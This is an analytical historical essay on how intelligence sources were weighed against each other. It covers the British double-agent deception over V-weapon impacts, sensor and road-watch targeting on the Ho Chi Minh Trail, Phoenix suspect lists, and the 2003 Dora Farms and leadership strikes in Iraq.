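The deception meant deciding who would be hit. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, reasoned that any bomb the defences did not shoot down had to fall somewhere, and that it should fall where fewer people lived. In 1944, inner London had about 10,400 people per square kilometre north of the Thames and 6,800 south of it, and the density fell further towards the suburbs. But the southern boroughs were already being hit by 3.8 bombs per square kilometre, against 2.4 in the north.

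Burri (2016), in *London under attack*, follows the argument through the Cabinet papers. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the Home Defence Executive, proposed moving the average point of impact about six miles further south-east. Officials estimated that this would save 2,200 lives a month compared with giving the Germans an accurate picture, and 1,600 compared with letting them believe they were on target. Ministers refused, saying it was not for the government to authorise a plan that would bring heavier casualties to parts of South London, and that if it came out "their position would be indefensible". They asked instead for reports that would confuse the enemy.

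Burri, a philosopher, thinks the ministers had a real moral reason. A government owes all its citizens equal protection, and this plan would have knowingly put one group in more danger to make everyone else safer. She compares it to a hostage rescue that leaves the weaker captives behind to give the others a better chance. But she concludes that the ministers gave this reason too much weight. Confusing the Germans would not have protected people equally either. It would only have made it harder to predict who would die, and it was expected to save far fewer lives.

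That seems right about the moral comparison, though the ministers were also plainly worried about being blamed. Their refusal did not last. The Chiefs of Staff resubmitted the plan and, according to Masterman, obtained a grudging directive in mid-August. The agents were to confirm the enemy's belief that he did not need to lengthen his range and could, "within limits", try to strengthen it. The bombardment from the French ramps ended about two weeks later.

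### Whether the bombs moved

The V-1 records do not support Masterman's claim that the Germans shortened their range considerably. When Jones plotted the first 24 hours of bombs, before any agent's report could have made a difference, the centre of the impacts was near Dulwich. The average for the whole summer was still in Dulwich. Evans and Delaney conclude that the deception did not significantly change where the bombs fell. They also cite Howard's official history of British deception (1990) and Hölsken's history of the V-weapons (1994) for statements by German missile officers that they never changed their aiming points.

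Those statements are less decisive than they look. An officer who believes that his bombs are on target has no reason to change his aim. If the regiment would have added four miles to the range after accurate reports, a successful deception would have left the average unchanged. The deception did not cause a correction, but it may have prevented one, since no record can show what the regiment would have done with honest spies.

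There is a similar dispute over the V-2. The first of these rockets hit London in September 1944, and the Germans could calculate when each would arrive. Agents therefore reported the locations of real impacts in central London, but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Masterman wrote that between 20 January and 17 February 1945 the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside the London region. MI5 told Churchill much the same, but it was assessing its own work.

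*Double cross* tested the claim on 1,115 recorded strikes. The simple average of their positions moved east, but it included rockets that fell as far away as Norwich. When a statistical model separated out the cluster around London, no clear eastward movement remained. *Double cross* concludes that the Germans were almost certainly deceived, but that the deception made little or no difference, mainly because the rockets were so inaccurate. About one in eight rockets in a cluster would land more than 20 kilometres from its centre.

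This conclusion is probably too firm. The model assigned an average of more than 20 rockets a week to the London cluster, enough to show a steady drift of several miles despite the scatter. But the analysis left out the centre for any two-week period when the cluster was more than 10 kilometres from Tower Bridge. The centre for the whole campaign was already about that far to the east-north-east, so a drift out of London could be missing from the results. A better argument against a large effect comes from Dornberger, who led the rocket's development and said that most intelligence arrived too late to correct the aim.

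Estimates of the lives saved depend on the same unknown. Masterman wrote of "many thousands", citing an expert who had calculated how many more people would have died if the impacts had averaged five miles further west. Andrew's authorised history of MI5 suggests that the deception prevented 1,300 deaths and 10,000 injuries. *Double cross* applies this estimate to the V-2, which makes the injury figure hard to believe, since all the V-2s that fell on Britain injured 6,523 people. For the V-1, the officials' forecasts imply a smaller figure. Their two estimates differ by 600 lives a month, which is the number they expected to save if the Germans merely thought they were on target and left the range alone. The deception probably saved no more than that from the V-1, and it may have saved no one.

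### The note on the map

The evidence about what the Germans believed is better. Jones's memoir reproduces a captured German map with two sets of V-1 impacts. Those plotted from the radio transmitters are short of the target, and those reported by the agents are beyond it. According to *Double cross*, a written comment on the map states that the agents were particularly reliable, so there must be something wrong with the radio direction-finding.

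Someone on the German side saw that the instruments and the agents' reports disagreed, and wrongly trusted the agents. The comment does not prove that Wachtel's whole regiment agreed, or that anyone changed a range setting because of it. Masterman also describes a captured map on which two weeks of agents' reports averaged out near Charing Cross, which would have suggested that the bombs were roughly on target rather than flying too far. Either message would have discouraged the Germans from lengthening the range, as they needed to.

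The only reason given on the map is the agents' reliability, a reputation the British had spent years creating. The transmitters were few and the method was new, while the agents were numerous and seemed to confirm one another. German handlers may also have had personal reasons to defend their agents. Masterman thought that most serious German blunders were due to officers who gained money or prestige from an agent and could not judge the agent's work honestly, but he was writing about the German service in general, not this map.

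The case shows that a trusted human source can override a correct machine reading. The transmitters were the only source the British had not corrupted, and their disagreement with the agents was the best warning the Germans had. The person who wrote the comment dismissed this disagreement because of the agents' reputation, although it was a reason to doubt that reputation. The agents were the worst kind of controlled source in the earlier arithmetic, one whose errors depend on the truth. The Germans could probably have tested the radio method without the agents, by taking bearings on a transmitter at a known place in France. If the bearings had been accurate, the Germans would have had to suspect the agents.

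## Laos and South Vietnam, 1966 to 1972: computed targets and local informers

In Laos the U.S. Air Force used sensors and computers to follow trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads that carried North Vietnamese supplies to the war in South Vietnam. It made little use of the CIA's human observers on the same roads. This was the opposite of the choice made in 1944 by someone on the German side, who believed the agents and blamed the radio equipment. In South Vietnam, the Phoenix programme kept a computerised list of suspected officials of the Viet Cong, the communist movement there. The list's information came largely from informers, defectors, prisoners and the police, and none came from sensors.

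### From a sensor to a strike

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004) traces the sensor system to 1966, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and wanted a barrier across Vietnam and Laos instead. He expected it to cost about $1 billion. The ground barrier in Vietnam was never finished, but the Air Force kept the part in Laos, code-named Igloo White. Aircraft dropped most of its roughly 20,000 sensors.

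Acoustic sensors hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground on landing and registered vibrations, including those from wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs. In the spring of 1972, the cheapest seismic sensor cost $619, a combined acoustic and seismic sensor cost $1,452, and a detector for the ignition systems of petrol engines cost $2,997, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history. The batteries lasted only weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacement sensors. Nalty reports that the whole surveillance network cost billions of dollars to set up and hundreds of millions a year to run.

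The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. Two IBM computers at the centre held the position of every sensor. If a string of seismic sensors went off, an operator could have a nearby microphone switched on to listen for trucks. This gave the centre a second source of its own, but not always an independent one, because thunder could shake a seismic sensor while the lightning set off an engine detector.

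The centre's most direct use of prediction was a technique called Commando Bolt. Aircraft planted up to four strings of sensors along a busy stretch of road, each with three to six sensors about 660 feet apart. The order in which the sensors went off gave a convoy's direction, and the time between signals gave its speed. A convoy that takes 45 seconds to get from one sensor to the next is moving at 10 miles an hour, so it should reach an aiming point two miles ahead in 12 minutes. If it slows to eight miles an hour, it will still be four-tenths of a mile short of that point when the bombs fall.

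An intelligence officer watched the console and used the computer to work out when the trucks would arrive. Beside him, a controller, usually a fighter pilot, radioed the time and the aiming point to an approaching aircraft. The aircraft's computer gave the crew the course, height and speed needed to put the bombs on the road at that moment. In the Air Force's version, the crew relied on radio navigation and did not have to find the trucks themselves.

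Predicting where a truck would be was much easier than predicting where a man will be at nine tomorrow, because the road fixed the route and the forecast covered only minutes. Even so, the results are hard to establish. Analysts credited the main Commando Bolt teams with destroying or damaging 888 trucks in 1,848 attacks during the dry season of 1969–70. The teams' Air Force planes dropped bomblets that did little harm except to tyres, radiators and fuel tanks. Major General Alton Slay, who later ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, which was in charge of these strikes, doubted that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck.

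The centre also made longer forecasts. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins* mentions predictions of the times and routes of future convoys. Analysts divided the area into sectors, estimated the traffic in each, and looked for possible truck parks or supply dumps where the sensors stopped detecting convoys.

After the first dry-season campaign, in 1969, the Seventh Air Force collected 159 responses to a questionnaire about the sensors. Thirty-five percent called the centre's intelligence entirely accurate, and only 4 percent said it was wrong as much as half the time. But few of the respondents could have known what had been under the trees, and some of them worked at the centre.

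### The people beside the road

The CIA's road-watch teams could have helped to answer that question. The reporting codes in an agency memo, *Road Watch Computer Program* (1968), indicate how much a watcher could see. A watcher could report whether a truck was empty or carried ammunition, food, fuel drums or wounded men, whereas a seismic sensor detected only the truck's vibrations. The codes also covered porters, bicycles and pack animals, and distinguished North Vietnamese soldiers from Chinese soldiers and from the Pathet Lao, the Laotian communists.

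The codes also separated "no activity" from "unable to observe because of weather", and one monthly report compared the hours a team spent watching with the hours it spent in position. These distinctions matter when human reports are used to check a machine, because a watcher who reports no trucks when the sensors count 20 contradicts the sensors only if he could see the road at the time.

The watchers were much slower than the sensors. By the first dry-season campaign, they no longer spoke directly to the airborne controllers. They reported to a headquarters at Savannakhet in Laos, which passed the information to Nakhon Phanom, and most of it apparently then went on to the Seventh Air Force near Saigon. General David Jones, the Seventh Air Force's vice commander, complained that the reports were slow and of doubtful reliability, and often omitted the trucks' direction. A truck doing 10 miles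 an hour covers five miles in half an hour, so a late report with no direction was nearly useless for hitting that truck, though it could still help locate a truck park or a new road.

The work was also dangerous, because the teams operated in territory the North Vietnamese controlled and helicopters had to land there to collect them. The Air Force had to stop bombing wherever a team was, and Jones gave this as a reason for preferring sensors. Sometimes a team turned up where he had planned a strike, and it took "lots of negotiations" to get the team out.

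Officers who worked more closely with the road-watch teams valued them more. Captain Ron Myers, who briefed crews at Nakhon Phanom, thought that the teams and other CIA sources produced some very good targets. His unit had pilots photograph these targets and sent the pictures to headquarters, but never got strikes approved. In the questionnaire, 56 percent named visual reconnaissance as the main influence on their planning, 27 percent named the sensors, and nobody named the teams. This is good evidence that the Air Force neglected the teams, but it doesn't show that their reports were wrong.

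The CIA had doubts about how Washington used the reports. The memo's writer guessed that offices made about 50 copies of every road-watch cable, and that some two dozen "war rooms" were analyzing the same data. These offices confused the teams' reports with those from sensors and pilots. The writer feared that the figures reaching the president were full of false confirmation and overlap. One convoy seen by a watcher, a sensor and a pilot could be counted as three, or circular reporting could make one sighting look like three.

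The proposed remedy was a computer file that would include each team's identity and reliability. The Army already had more than 33,000 road-watch records on tape, covering September 1966 to April 1968. The CIA hoped that a computer could find reports that did not fit the usual pattern, which might mean that a team was inventing them or that the enemy controlled it. This check would probably have caught careless fabricators, but not a team that invented reports of ordinary traffic. It would also have made an honest team that discovered a new road look suspicious, although the memo's writer did list new routes among the possible explanations for an odd report.

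### Deceiving the sensors

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. One of their generals, Dinh Duc Thieu, believed his side could recognise the aircraft that dropped them, because these dived at a shallower angle than bombers and the sensors seemed to fall more slowly. Once soldiers knew roughly where a sensor had landed, they could destroy it, avoid it or feed it false signals. Nalty suggests that they might have played a recording of trucks. They also drove animals up the trail, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to set off sensors designed to detect people by smell.

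The North Vietnamese also tricked aircrews with dummy truck parks made up of wooden or canvas vehicles. They put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, so that gunfire would start a convincing blaze and a crew would report another truck destroyed. Some errors occurred without any enemy deception. Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at the centre, recalled recordings of voices that might have come from a trail in Laos, but might also have been radio interference from an airfield in Thailand or the Saigon police.

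The most serious gap was that the sensors could monitor a road only after someone had found it, and at the peak of the bombing the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road a day. In 1972 their tanks came all the way down the trail undetected and appeared in South Vietnam. Human watchers could not cover every road either, but they could discover roads missing from the computer's map.

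### How many trucks

The Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. It based this figure mainly on reports from aircrews, who often flew at night and over forest. At the start of the 1969–70 dry season, it began sending aircraft at dawn to photograph places where crews had reported hits. In six weeks the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The other 96 reports could still be true, because the crews may have given the wrong position or the North Vietnamese may have dragged the wrecks away. Even so, the result should have lowered confidence in the claims, but the Air Force left its total unchanged.

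Analysts then derived further estimates from these claims. In the first dry-season campaign, they counted each destroyed truck as 2.09 tons of lost supplies and each damaged one as 0.52 tons, and added estimates for fires and explosions at supply dumps. They concluded that only 18 percent of the cargo entering southern Laos had reached the battlefields in South Vietnam. They also calculated that air strikes had killed 20,723 people, a calculation Nalty calls "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics". They based it on the number of bombs dropped, the casualties each might cause, and an assumed death rate among soldiers on the trail.

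Analysts in Washington discounted the truck claims, counting 75 percent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 percent of those reported damaged, according to the CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972). (The Air & Space Forces Association describes this formula as a 75 percent discount, which seems to be a misreading.) The memo also estimates how many trucks North Vietnam imported and how many it still had, which provides a way to test the formula.

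| Estimate of trucks lost in North Vietnam and Laos, 1965–71 | Method | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force claim | Trucks reported destroyed, mostly by pilots | 54,319 |
| Washington's "effective" losses | 75% of those reported destroyed plus 25% of those reported damaged | About 47,500 |
| Losses implied by the stock of trucks | Early wartime stock plus imports, minus the stock in early 1972 | About 23,000 to 30,000 |

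The last row is a rough calculation from the memo's estimates of 10,000 to 12,000 trucks early in the war, 36,400 imported, and 18,000 to 23,000 remaining. It suggests that true losses, including trucks that wore out, were around half the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. Even the discounted figure looks too high. The memo acknowledges this but adds that the import figures might be too low.

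The claims for 1971 are the hardest to believe. The Air Force reported 17,757 trucks destroyed that year. The CIA's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (1971) estimated in March that about 2,500 trucks were assigned to southern Laos, and that usually no more than half of them were on the road on any night. If the Air Force's count was right, the North Vietnamese would have had to replace the whole fleet about seven times in a year.

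The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has defended the claims by arguing that truck kills in Laos roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports. But from 1969 to 1971, when most of the bombing was in Laos, the Air Force claimed about 32,600 trucks destroyed, while the CIA estimated imports at 16,700. Mark could be right only if the CIA missed a large share of the imports.

The CIA also rejected what it called the "numbers game" and asked instead whether the enemy in South Vietnam had enough supplies to fight when it chose. Its "highly reliable sources", who according to the Air & Space Forces Association were agents in the enemy's ranks, indicated that enough was getting through. This was a better use of human sources than asking them to confirm individual trucks, because their information came from the other end of the trail and did not depend on the pilots' reports. The North Vietnamese invasion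 of March 1972 suggests that the sources were right, although it does not show how many trucks the bombing had destroyed.

### The Phoenix lists

Phoenix ran from 1968 to 1972. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) describes it as the main American effort to coordinate intelligence and operations against the Viet Cong's underground organisation. The CIA designed the programme, and South Vietnamese forces carried out much of it. They were looking for civilians with a role in the movement, who often lived among everyone else and whom sensors could not distinguish from their neighbours.

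Readex, a publisher of historical newspapers, lists the sources as police, rural development teams, paid informants, defectors and people detained during operations. The rules sorted suspects into several levels of complicity and "technically" required three witnesses to justify a detention. Because the witness requirement applied only to detention, it did not protect people killed in raids.

Three witnesses are much stronger evidence when their reports are independent than when they share a source. In an invented example, a district has 1,000 adults, 20 of them Viet Cong officials, and an informer names 30 percent of the officials and 2 percent of everyone else. He is 15 times as likely to name any given official as any given innocent person, but innocent people so outnumber officials that he names 6 officials and about 20 innocent people. Someone he names therefore has only a 23 percent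 chance of being an official. That chance rises to almost 99 percent if three such informers independently name the same person, but stays at 23 percent if all three are repeating one rumour.

Asking informers for names is riskier than asking the driver to check a prediction. The driver is asked about a man the service has already identified and a forecast that is probably right, whereas an informer can pick from a whole district and may choose a creditor, a rival or whoever will earn him a payment. Relatives who share his grudge can supply the other two witnesses. Critics of Phoenix accused informers of settling private scores and officials of taking bribes, but there is no reliable count of how often either happened. American planners also set monthly quotas for "neutralising" suspects, which meant killing them, capturing them or persuading them to defect. An official who was short of his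 quota had little reason to check whether the three witnesses were independent.

A weak accusation could look stronger once it was in the computer. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, analysed a surviving government database of 73,712 civilian suspects, with up to 45 attributes for each. An entry with a name, a position and a category looks like the result of an investigation, even if it began with one neighbour's remark. A policeman who found the name there might take it as confirmation of a new rumour, or suggest it to a prisoner who was eager to agree, and the file would grow although nobody had learned anything more about the suspect.

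In Laos the human watchers had at least seen the road, and analysts could compare the truck claims with photographs, imports and the trucks still in storage. Phoenix had no similar check on its lists. If a patrol killed a villager whose name was on a list, the death counted as a success, whether or not the accusation was true.

### Who was on the lists

The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 13* gives the official figure of 20,000 insurgents killed and the official view that the overwhelming majority died in shootouts with police or provincial forces. The usual total for the whole programme is 81,740 people neutralised, of whom 26,369 were killed. These figures count people whom the authorities classed as Viet Cong, so they don't show whether the classification was right. Deaths in shootouts also make the lists harder to judge, because a patrol may have identified a man only after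 killing him.

Opponents of the war called Phoenix an assassination programme. William Colby, the American official most closely associated with it, acknowledged in his memoir that some assassinations had taken place, but maintained that its procedures never sanctioned them. Historians who consider the programme effective point to Vietnamese communists' admissions that it decimated the Viet Cong. These admissions are the best evidence in its favour, because they come from people who knew who their officials were. But Phoenix could have crippled the Viet Cong and still have killed or imprisoned many people who had nothing to do with them.

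Douglass did not assume that the official categories were right. He used unsupervised machine learning, which groups similar cases without being given the correct answers in advance, and found distinct kinds of suspects. Treating everyone on the lists as the same sort of target, as both defenders and critics of Phoenix tend to do, is therefore misleading. But the method can find patterns only in what officials recorded. If an informer invented an accusation and a clerk filed it in the usual form, the method would probably group it with the true ones.

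## Iraq, 2003: an informant, a satellite image and a bunker that did not exist

Nobody could check most of the informers behind the Phoenix lists, but in March 2003 the CIA had a satellite image to compare with what its informants at a farm on the edge of Baghdad said. The informants expected Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, to spend the night there, and the image appeared to support this. President George W. Bush had planned to start bombing Iraq two days later, but he ordered an attack on the farm at once. Human sources made the prediction and a satellite image served as the check, the reverse of the example with the driver.

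### The informants at the farm

Luis Rueda, who ran the CIA's Iraq Operations Group, told his story about twenty years later in a Spyscape podcast, *The Strike on Saddam*. Woodward (2004), in *US Aimed for Hussein as War Began*, gives a fuller account, written much closer to the events. He calls the head of the group "Saul", who is almost certainly Rueda, because in both accounts the head of the group tells Bush how sorry he feels for him. The two accounts agree on most of what happened, but not on when Saddam was supposed to be at the farm.

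The CIA had given satellite phones to 87 informants inside Iraq, who called a camp in the Kurdish mountains. Two brothers there took the calls in Arabic, and a CIA officer named Tim turned them into reports for headquarters. The most important informant belonged to Saddam's Special Security Organization and ran some of the communications links Saddam used as he moved around. He was not at the farm himself, but passed on what he was told by a colleague who had gone there to help with communications and by Rokan, who ran security there.

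The site, Dora Farms, was a Saddam family compound on the Tigris. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan's Defect*, it was about 700 yards long and 300 wide, with five villas and about ten smaller buildings that housed guards and supplies.

### From the first call to the bombs

All times here are Baghdad time, eight hours ahead of Washington. At about 6:15 p.m. on 19 March, the main informant reported that his colleague had noticed a large security detail at the farm, and that people were stocking food. It looked like a family gathering. At CIA headquarters, Saul checked the latest overhead images and found 36 security vehicles under the palm trees. George Tenet, the CIA's director, thought they were just the kind that accompanied Saddam, according to his recollection in *Today in Manhunting History March 19* (2012).

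Some time after 8:30 p.m., Tim heard that Rokan had seen Saddam himself. Saddam had left about eight hours earlier for meetings but "must" be coming back to sleep. Tim understood that "must" meant "maybe", but felt he had to report the words he had been given.

Tenet and Rueda took the reports and the images to the Pentagon at about 11:15 p.m., then to the White House. When Bush asked how good the sources were, Saul said the information was "about 75 percent certain". Neither account explains how he reached that figure. He also acknowledged that only Rokan had reported on Saddam's own movements.

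Soon after midnight, during the meeting, another report arrived. According to the report, Saddam's two sons were at the farm with their families, Saddam would be back at 2:30 or 3 a.m., and the farm had a bunker that one informant had gone inside and paced out.

The reported bunker changed the plan, because the cruise missiles the military had proposed could be ready within two hours but could not reach anyone deep underground. A strike on the bunker required 2,000-pound penetrating bombs, which a pilot would have to carry to Baghdad in an F-117, a stealth aircraft that relied on darkness. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, at first said that no F-117 was ready, then learned that the squadron in Qatar had already loaded one. The Air Force estimated that a single aircraft had a 50 percent chance of getting through and delivering its bombs, so Franks ordered two.

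Bush kept asking about women and children. According to Rueda, the group decided to spare several buildings where families were probably sleeping. Rueda said this also ruled out many of the bedrooms where Saddam might be, and that Saddam was not going to sleep in the barn.

Bush gave the order at 3:12 a.m., three minutes before Franks's deadline. The aircraft took off at 3:38, and warships launched about 40 cruise missiles an hour later. Before the bombs fell, an informant reported that a convoy of the kind that might carry Saddam had pulled into the farm. Bush asked whether it was full of children. The missiles were already in flight and had no self-destruct mechanism, so they could not be stopped whatever the answer was.

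Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Baghdad Strikes* (2003) puts the bomb release at 5:30 a.m., after first light. Other accounts give times as early as 3:15, but the later time fits the take-off time and the air-raid sirens, which sounded in Baghdad at about 5:30.

Rueda remembers a different forecast, in which Saddam would arrive between midnight and 1 a.m. and leave by 3 or 4. Bush had publicly given Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the Americans did not want to attack before that deadline. Rueda says the CIA warned that there was only a "very slim likelihood" of finding Saddam there at sunrise. If he is right, the officials went ahead with the attack knowing that the informant had expected Saddam to leave at least an hour and a half before the bombs fell.

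Woodward's version of the forecast is probably more accurate, because he interviewed participants within a year and several of Rueda's clock times conflict with the Air Force's. Rueda may have merged the forecast with a later debriefing, in which someone claimed that Saddam had visited the farm and left by 1 a.m. But even in Woodward's version, the last sighting of Saddam was about 17 hours old when the bombs fell, and such reports lose value quickly.

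### Why the cars proved so little

Rueda says that analysts had never seen so many vehicles at the farm. That was a good reason to think something unusual was happening, but the informants had already reported a family gathering with heavy security. To help show whether Saddam himself would be there, the vehicles had to be much more likely to come for him than for his family.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the informants alone made it 60 percent likely that Saddam was coming, and that as many security vehicles as the image showed would be there on 90 percent of the nights when he came and on 60 percent of the nights when his family gathered without him. The image then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the chance that he was coming from 60 percent to 69 percent. It would raise the chance much more if the vehicles almost never came without him, but an invasion was hours or days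 away, and his relatives also had reason to gather under guard, move valuables or prepare to flee. Searchers later found the remains of a garbage truck at the farm among thousands of scraps of burnt dollar bills, and concluded that someone had used the truck to move cash around the country.

Saddam's own habits weakened the evidence further. According to Rueda, he rarely used armed convoys and preferred a taxi with one or two bodyguards. He would also announce three different destinations so that nobody knew where he was really going. If so, the presence of 36 security vehicles might even have suggested that he was somewhere else.

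The image showed that the informants were probably telling the truth about the guards, so an analyst could reasonably trust them more. But the informants had seen the guards, whereas Saddam's return was a forecast, and confirming the part of a report that is visible by satellite does little to confirm the rest.

Looking at the family's other compounds that evening would have been a better test. If cars had gathered under the trees at several of them, the cars at Dora Farms would have meant very little. Neither Rueda nor Woodward mentions such a comparison. An earlier strike should also have lowered expectations. In December 1998, the Clinton administration fired cruise missiles at the same compound, also on intelligence that Saddam was there, and Iraqi officials later said he was not.

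The informants were also less independent of one another than they seemed. Tenet told Bush that the CIA had "two guys close to Saddam" and was in direct contact with both. But in Woodward's account, the crucial midnight report came from the main informant, who had pieced it together from what both men told him, so a mistake of his would have looked like agreement between the two men.

Tim also pressed the Kurdish brothers to deliver. When calls kept dropping, he shouted at them that the fate of their nation depended on them and that they would lose their place in a new Iraqi government if they let him down. He later reflected that the informants had not wanted to disappoint. Secretary of State Colin Powell found it a little curious that they had learned so much, but he recommended the strike, as did everyone else Bush asked.

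### The word that became a bunker

The informants' report used the Arabic word *manzul*, which Woodward translates as "place of refuge" or "bunker". Tim chose "bunker". *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders* (Jehl and Schmitt, 2004) reports that a senior intelligence official later confirmed this. The word is very close to *manzil*, an ordinary Arabic word for a house.

The translation can't be the whole explanation, because the report also gave the bunker's distance from the main houses and the thickness, in metres, of its concrete and the earth above it. When Tim searched the farm after the strike, he found an underground pantry attached to the main house and wondered whether the informants had meant that. The narrator of the Spyscape podcast says that it was an air-raid shelter and that the source probably did not know the difference. Either structure could explain an honest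 report of an underground room. Neither fully explains the thick concrete, which may have come from an informant's guess or from a misunderstanding as the report passed from one man to the next.

The measurements probably made the report more convincing, since an invented bunker seems less likely to come with dimensions. But the people in the White House had no separate evidence for them. When Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, asked where the bunker was, Saul was not sure. Hadley and the CIA's deputy director tried to sketch it from the photographs.

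The mistake also affected where the bombs went. A senior intelligence official and a senior officer told Jehl and Schmitt that Saddam might have been above ground, in one of the houses that survived. If so, the informants were right that he was there, but the false report of a bunker helped to save him.

### The searches, and the CIA's defence of its report

After the attack, an informant reported that rescuers had dug Saddam out of the rubble, that he was blue and that they had given him oxygen. Tenet telephoned the White House with a message for Bush: "We got the son of a bitch." The informant's report came from the same network as the original prediction, so it was weak evidence that the prediction had been right. A cruise missile had killed Rokan, the only informant who had claimed to see Saddam at the farm that day, so nobody could question him further. Within hours Saddam was on Iraqi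 television, though nobody in Washington could tell whether the speech was live.

Colonel Tim Madere, who searched sensitive sites for the U.S. Army, examined the farm twice, and the CIA searched it once. CBS News' *At Saddam's Bombed Palace* reports that they found huge craters but no underground facility and no bodies. "We didn't find any bodies or bunkers," Madere said in the Associated Press' *Search Reveals No Sign of Saddam* (2003). The main palace was still standing, with its windows blown out, and he thought someone inside could have survived.

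The searches showed that there was no bunker. They were much weaker evidence about whether Saddam had been there, because the teams arrived more than a month after the attack and a man who had visited and gone would probably have left no trace in the craters.

A week after the strike, the CIA was still defending its report. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the report was "as ironclad as you can get" and that nobody at the agency had "a shred of doubt". In December 2003, according to Fox News' *U.S. Believes Early Saddam Info Accurate*, officials still believed that Saddam had been at the farm, and said that interrogations of his associates supported much of the intelligence. By June 2004 the CIA held that he had "probably" been there, but internal reviews had not settled the matter.

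The Irish Times' *Saddam sought familiar refuge* reports that Saddam told the FBI in 2004 that he had never been in the neighbourhood the Americans bombed. Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, also states flatly that he was not at the farm. Saddam was a prisoner with a reputation to protect, so his denial isn't decisive, but the associates who contradicted him were probably prisoners too and may have been trying to please their interrogators.

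Saddam may have visited the farm on 19 March, but there is no good reason to think he was there at 5:30 the next morning. The CIA's later defence blurred this difference, because "Saddam was at Dora Farms that night" could be true even though the prediction that mattered, that he would be there when the bombs landed, was false.

### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

Dora Farms was the first of 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders between 19 March and 18 April 2003. The strikes targeted at least 13 men and killed none of them. The main public investigation is Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of its December 2003 report on the invasion. The organization's team was in Iraq from 29 April to 1 June 2003, visited ten cities and conducted more than 200 interviews. It studied four of the leadership strikes in detail and counted 42 civilian deaths.

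| Place and date | Intended target | Civilians killed | What became of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora Farms, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam and his sons | 1 | Troops captured Saddam in December 2003; his sons died in July |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | General Ali Hassan al-Majid, "Chemical Ali" | 17 | Captured in August 2003 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam and perhaps his sons | About 18 | As above |
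| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, 8 April | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | 6 | Captured about a week later |

In Basra, the bombs destroyed the houses on both sides of the target. One neighbour, Abid Hassan Hamudi, lost ten members of his family, and the other, Abd al-Hussain Yunis al-Tayyar, lost seven. Al-Tayyar said that Iraqi intelligence officers had been staying in the house between them, but Hamudi said it was empty. Neither man had ever seen al-Majid there. Two days after the strike, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that al-Majid's "reign of terror" was over.

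In al-Karrada, a relative of the dead suspected that a jealous rival had given the family's name to the Americans. But a Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that careless communications had revealed Watban's supposed location, which probably means an intercepted phone call.

According to Human Rights Watch, the campaign relied largely on the positions of Thuraya satellite phones, and the supporting intelligence was inadequate. It thought that satellite images and other intercepts had yielded little, and that increased vehicle activity "seems not to have been meaningful". It believed the phone positions had probably been corroborated mainly by human sources. Since every strike failed, it concluded that human intelligence was "completely unreliable".

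A strike can fail because the source was wrong, because the target left before the bombs arrived, or because the bombs hit the wrong building. Senior officers told Jehl and Schmitt that some reports from spies or intercepts might have been accurate but out of date by the time of the attack. The investigators studied four strikes closely, and nobody has published the source reports behind all 50.

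Still, 50 failures in 50 strikes are hard to attribute to bad luck. If each strike had even a 6 percent chance of killing its target, the chance of all 50 failing would be only about 5 percent. This assumes that the strikes were independent, which they probably weren't entirely, because some targeted the same man and may have relied on the same informants. Even so, the record is very difficult to reconcile with intelligence that was usually right about where the target would be.

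The failures also did little to change the method during the campaign. A senior official at Central Command, which ran the war, told Human Rights Watch that damage assessment was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting. Nobody could lower an informant's rating for a wrong location without knowing whether the target had been in the building.

### What 100 metres means

A Thuraya phone contained a GPS chip, and American intelligence could obtain its coordinates by intercepting a call. The manufacturer said the position was accurate to within 100 metres. A circle with that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, enough for almost 80 houses if each house and its share of the street takes up 400 square metres.

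The satellite-guided bombs used in al-Mansur were much more accurate than the phone's location. Half of them should land within 13 metres of the aiming point, a circle of about 530 square metres. The phone's circle is 59 times as large. A bomb could therefore hit the house the crew aimed at while the caller was in another house down the street.

The one-in-80 figure is probably too pessimistic, because positions usually cluster towards the middle of the circle and an analyst might recognise a likely house from its walls or guards. But a Thuraya phone works only outdoors, with a clear view of the sky, so even a perfect position would have placed the caller in a garden, on a roof or at a street corner, without showing which building the caller entered after hanging up.

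Tracking a phone did not reveal who was calling either. Saddam told the FBI that he had used a telephone only twice in more than a decade. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle 2009) summarises him as saying that he never used one. If either version is roughly true, a call that seemed to lead to Saddam almost certainly came from somebody else. Iraqi leaders could also have used the phones as bait, since it was publicly known that the Americans could track them. On 3 April, Central Command told its own troops to stop using Thuraya phones because the service might be compromised.

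Slate argued soon after Saddam's capture that the bombs' accuracy had given planners false confidence. No commander would have tried to hit one man in a residential area with a bomb that missed by 100 metres, but aiming an accurate bomb using an inaccurate position had much the same effect.

### Al-Mansur, 7 April

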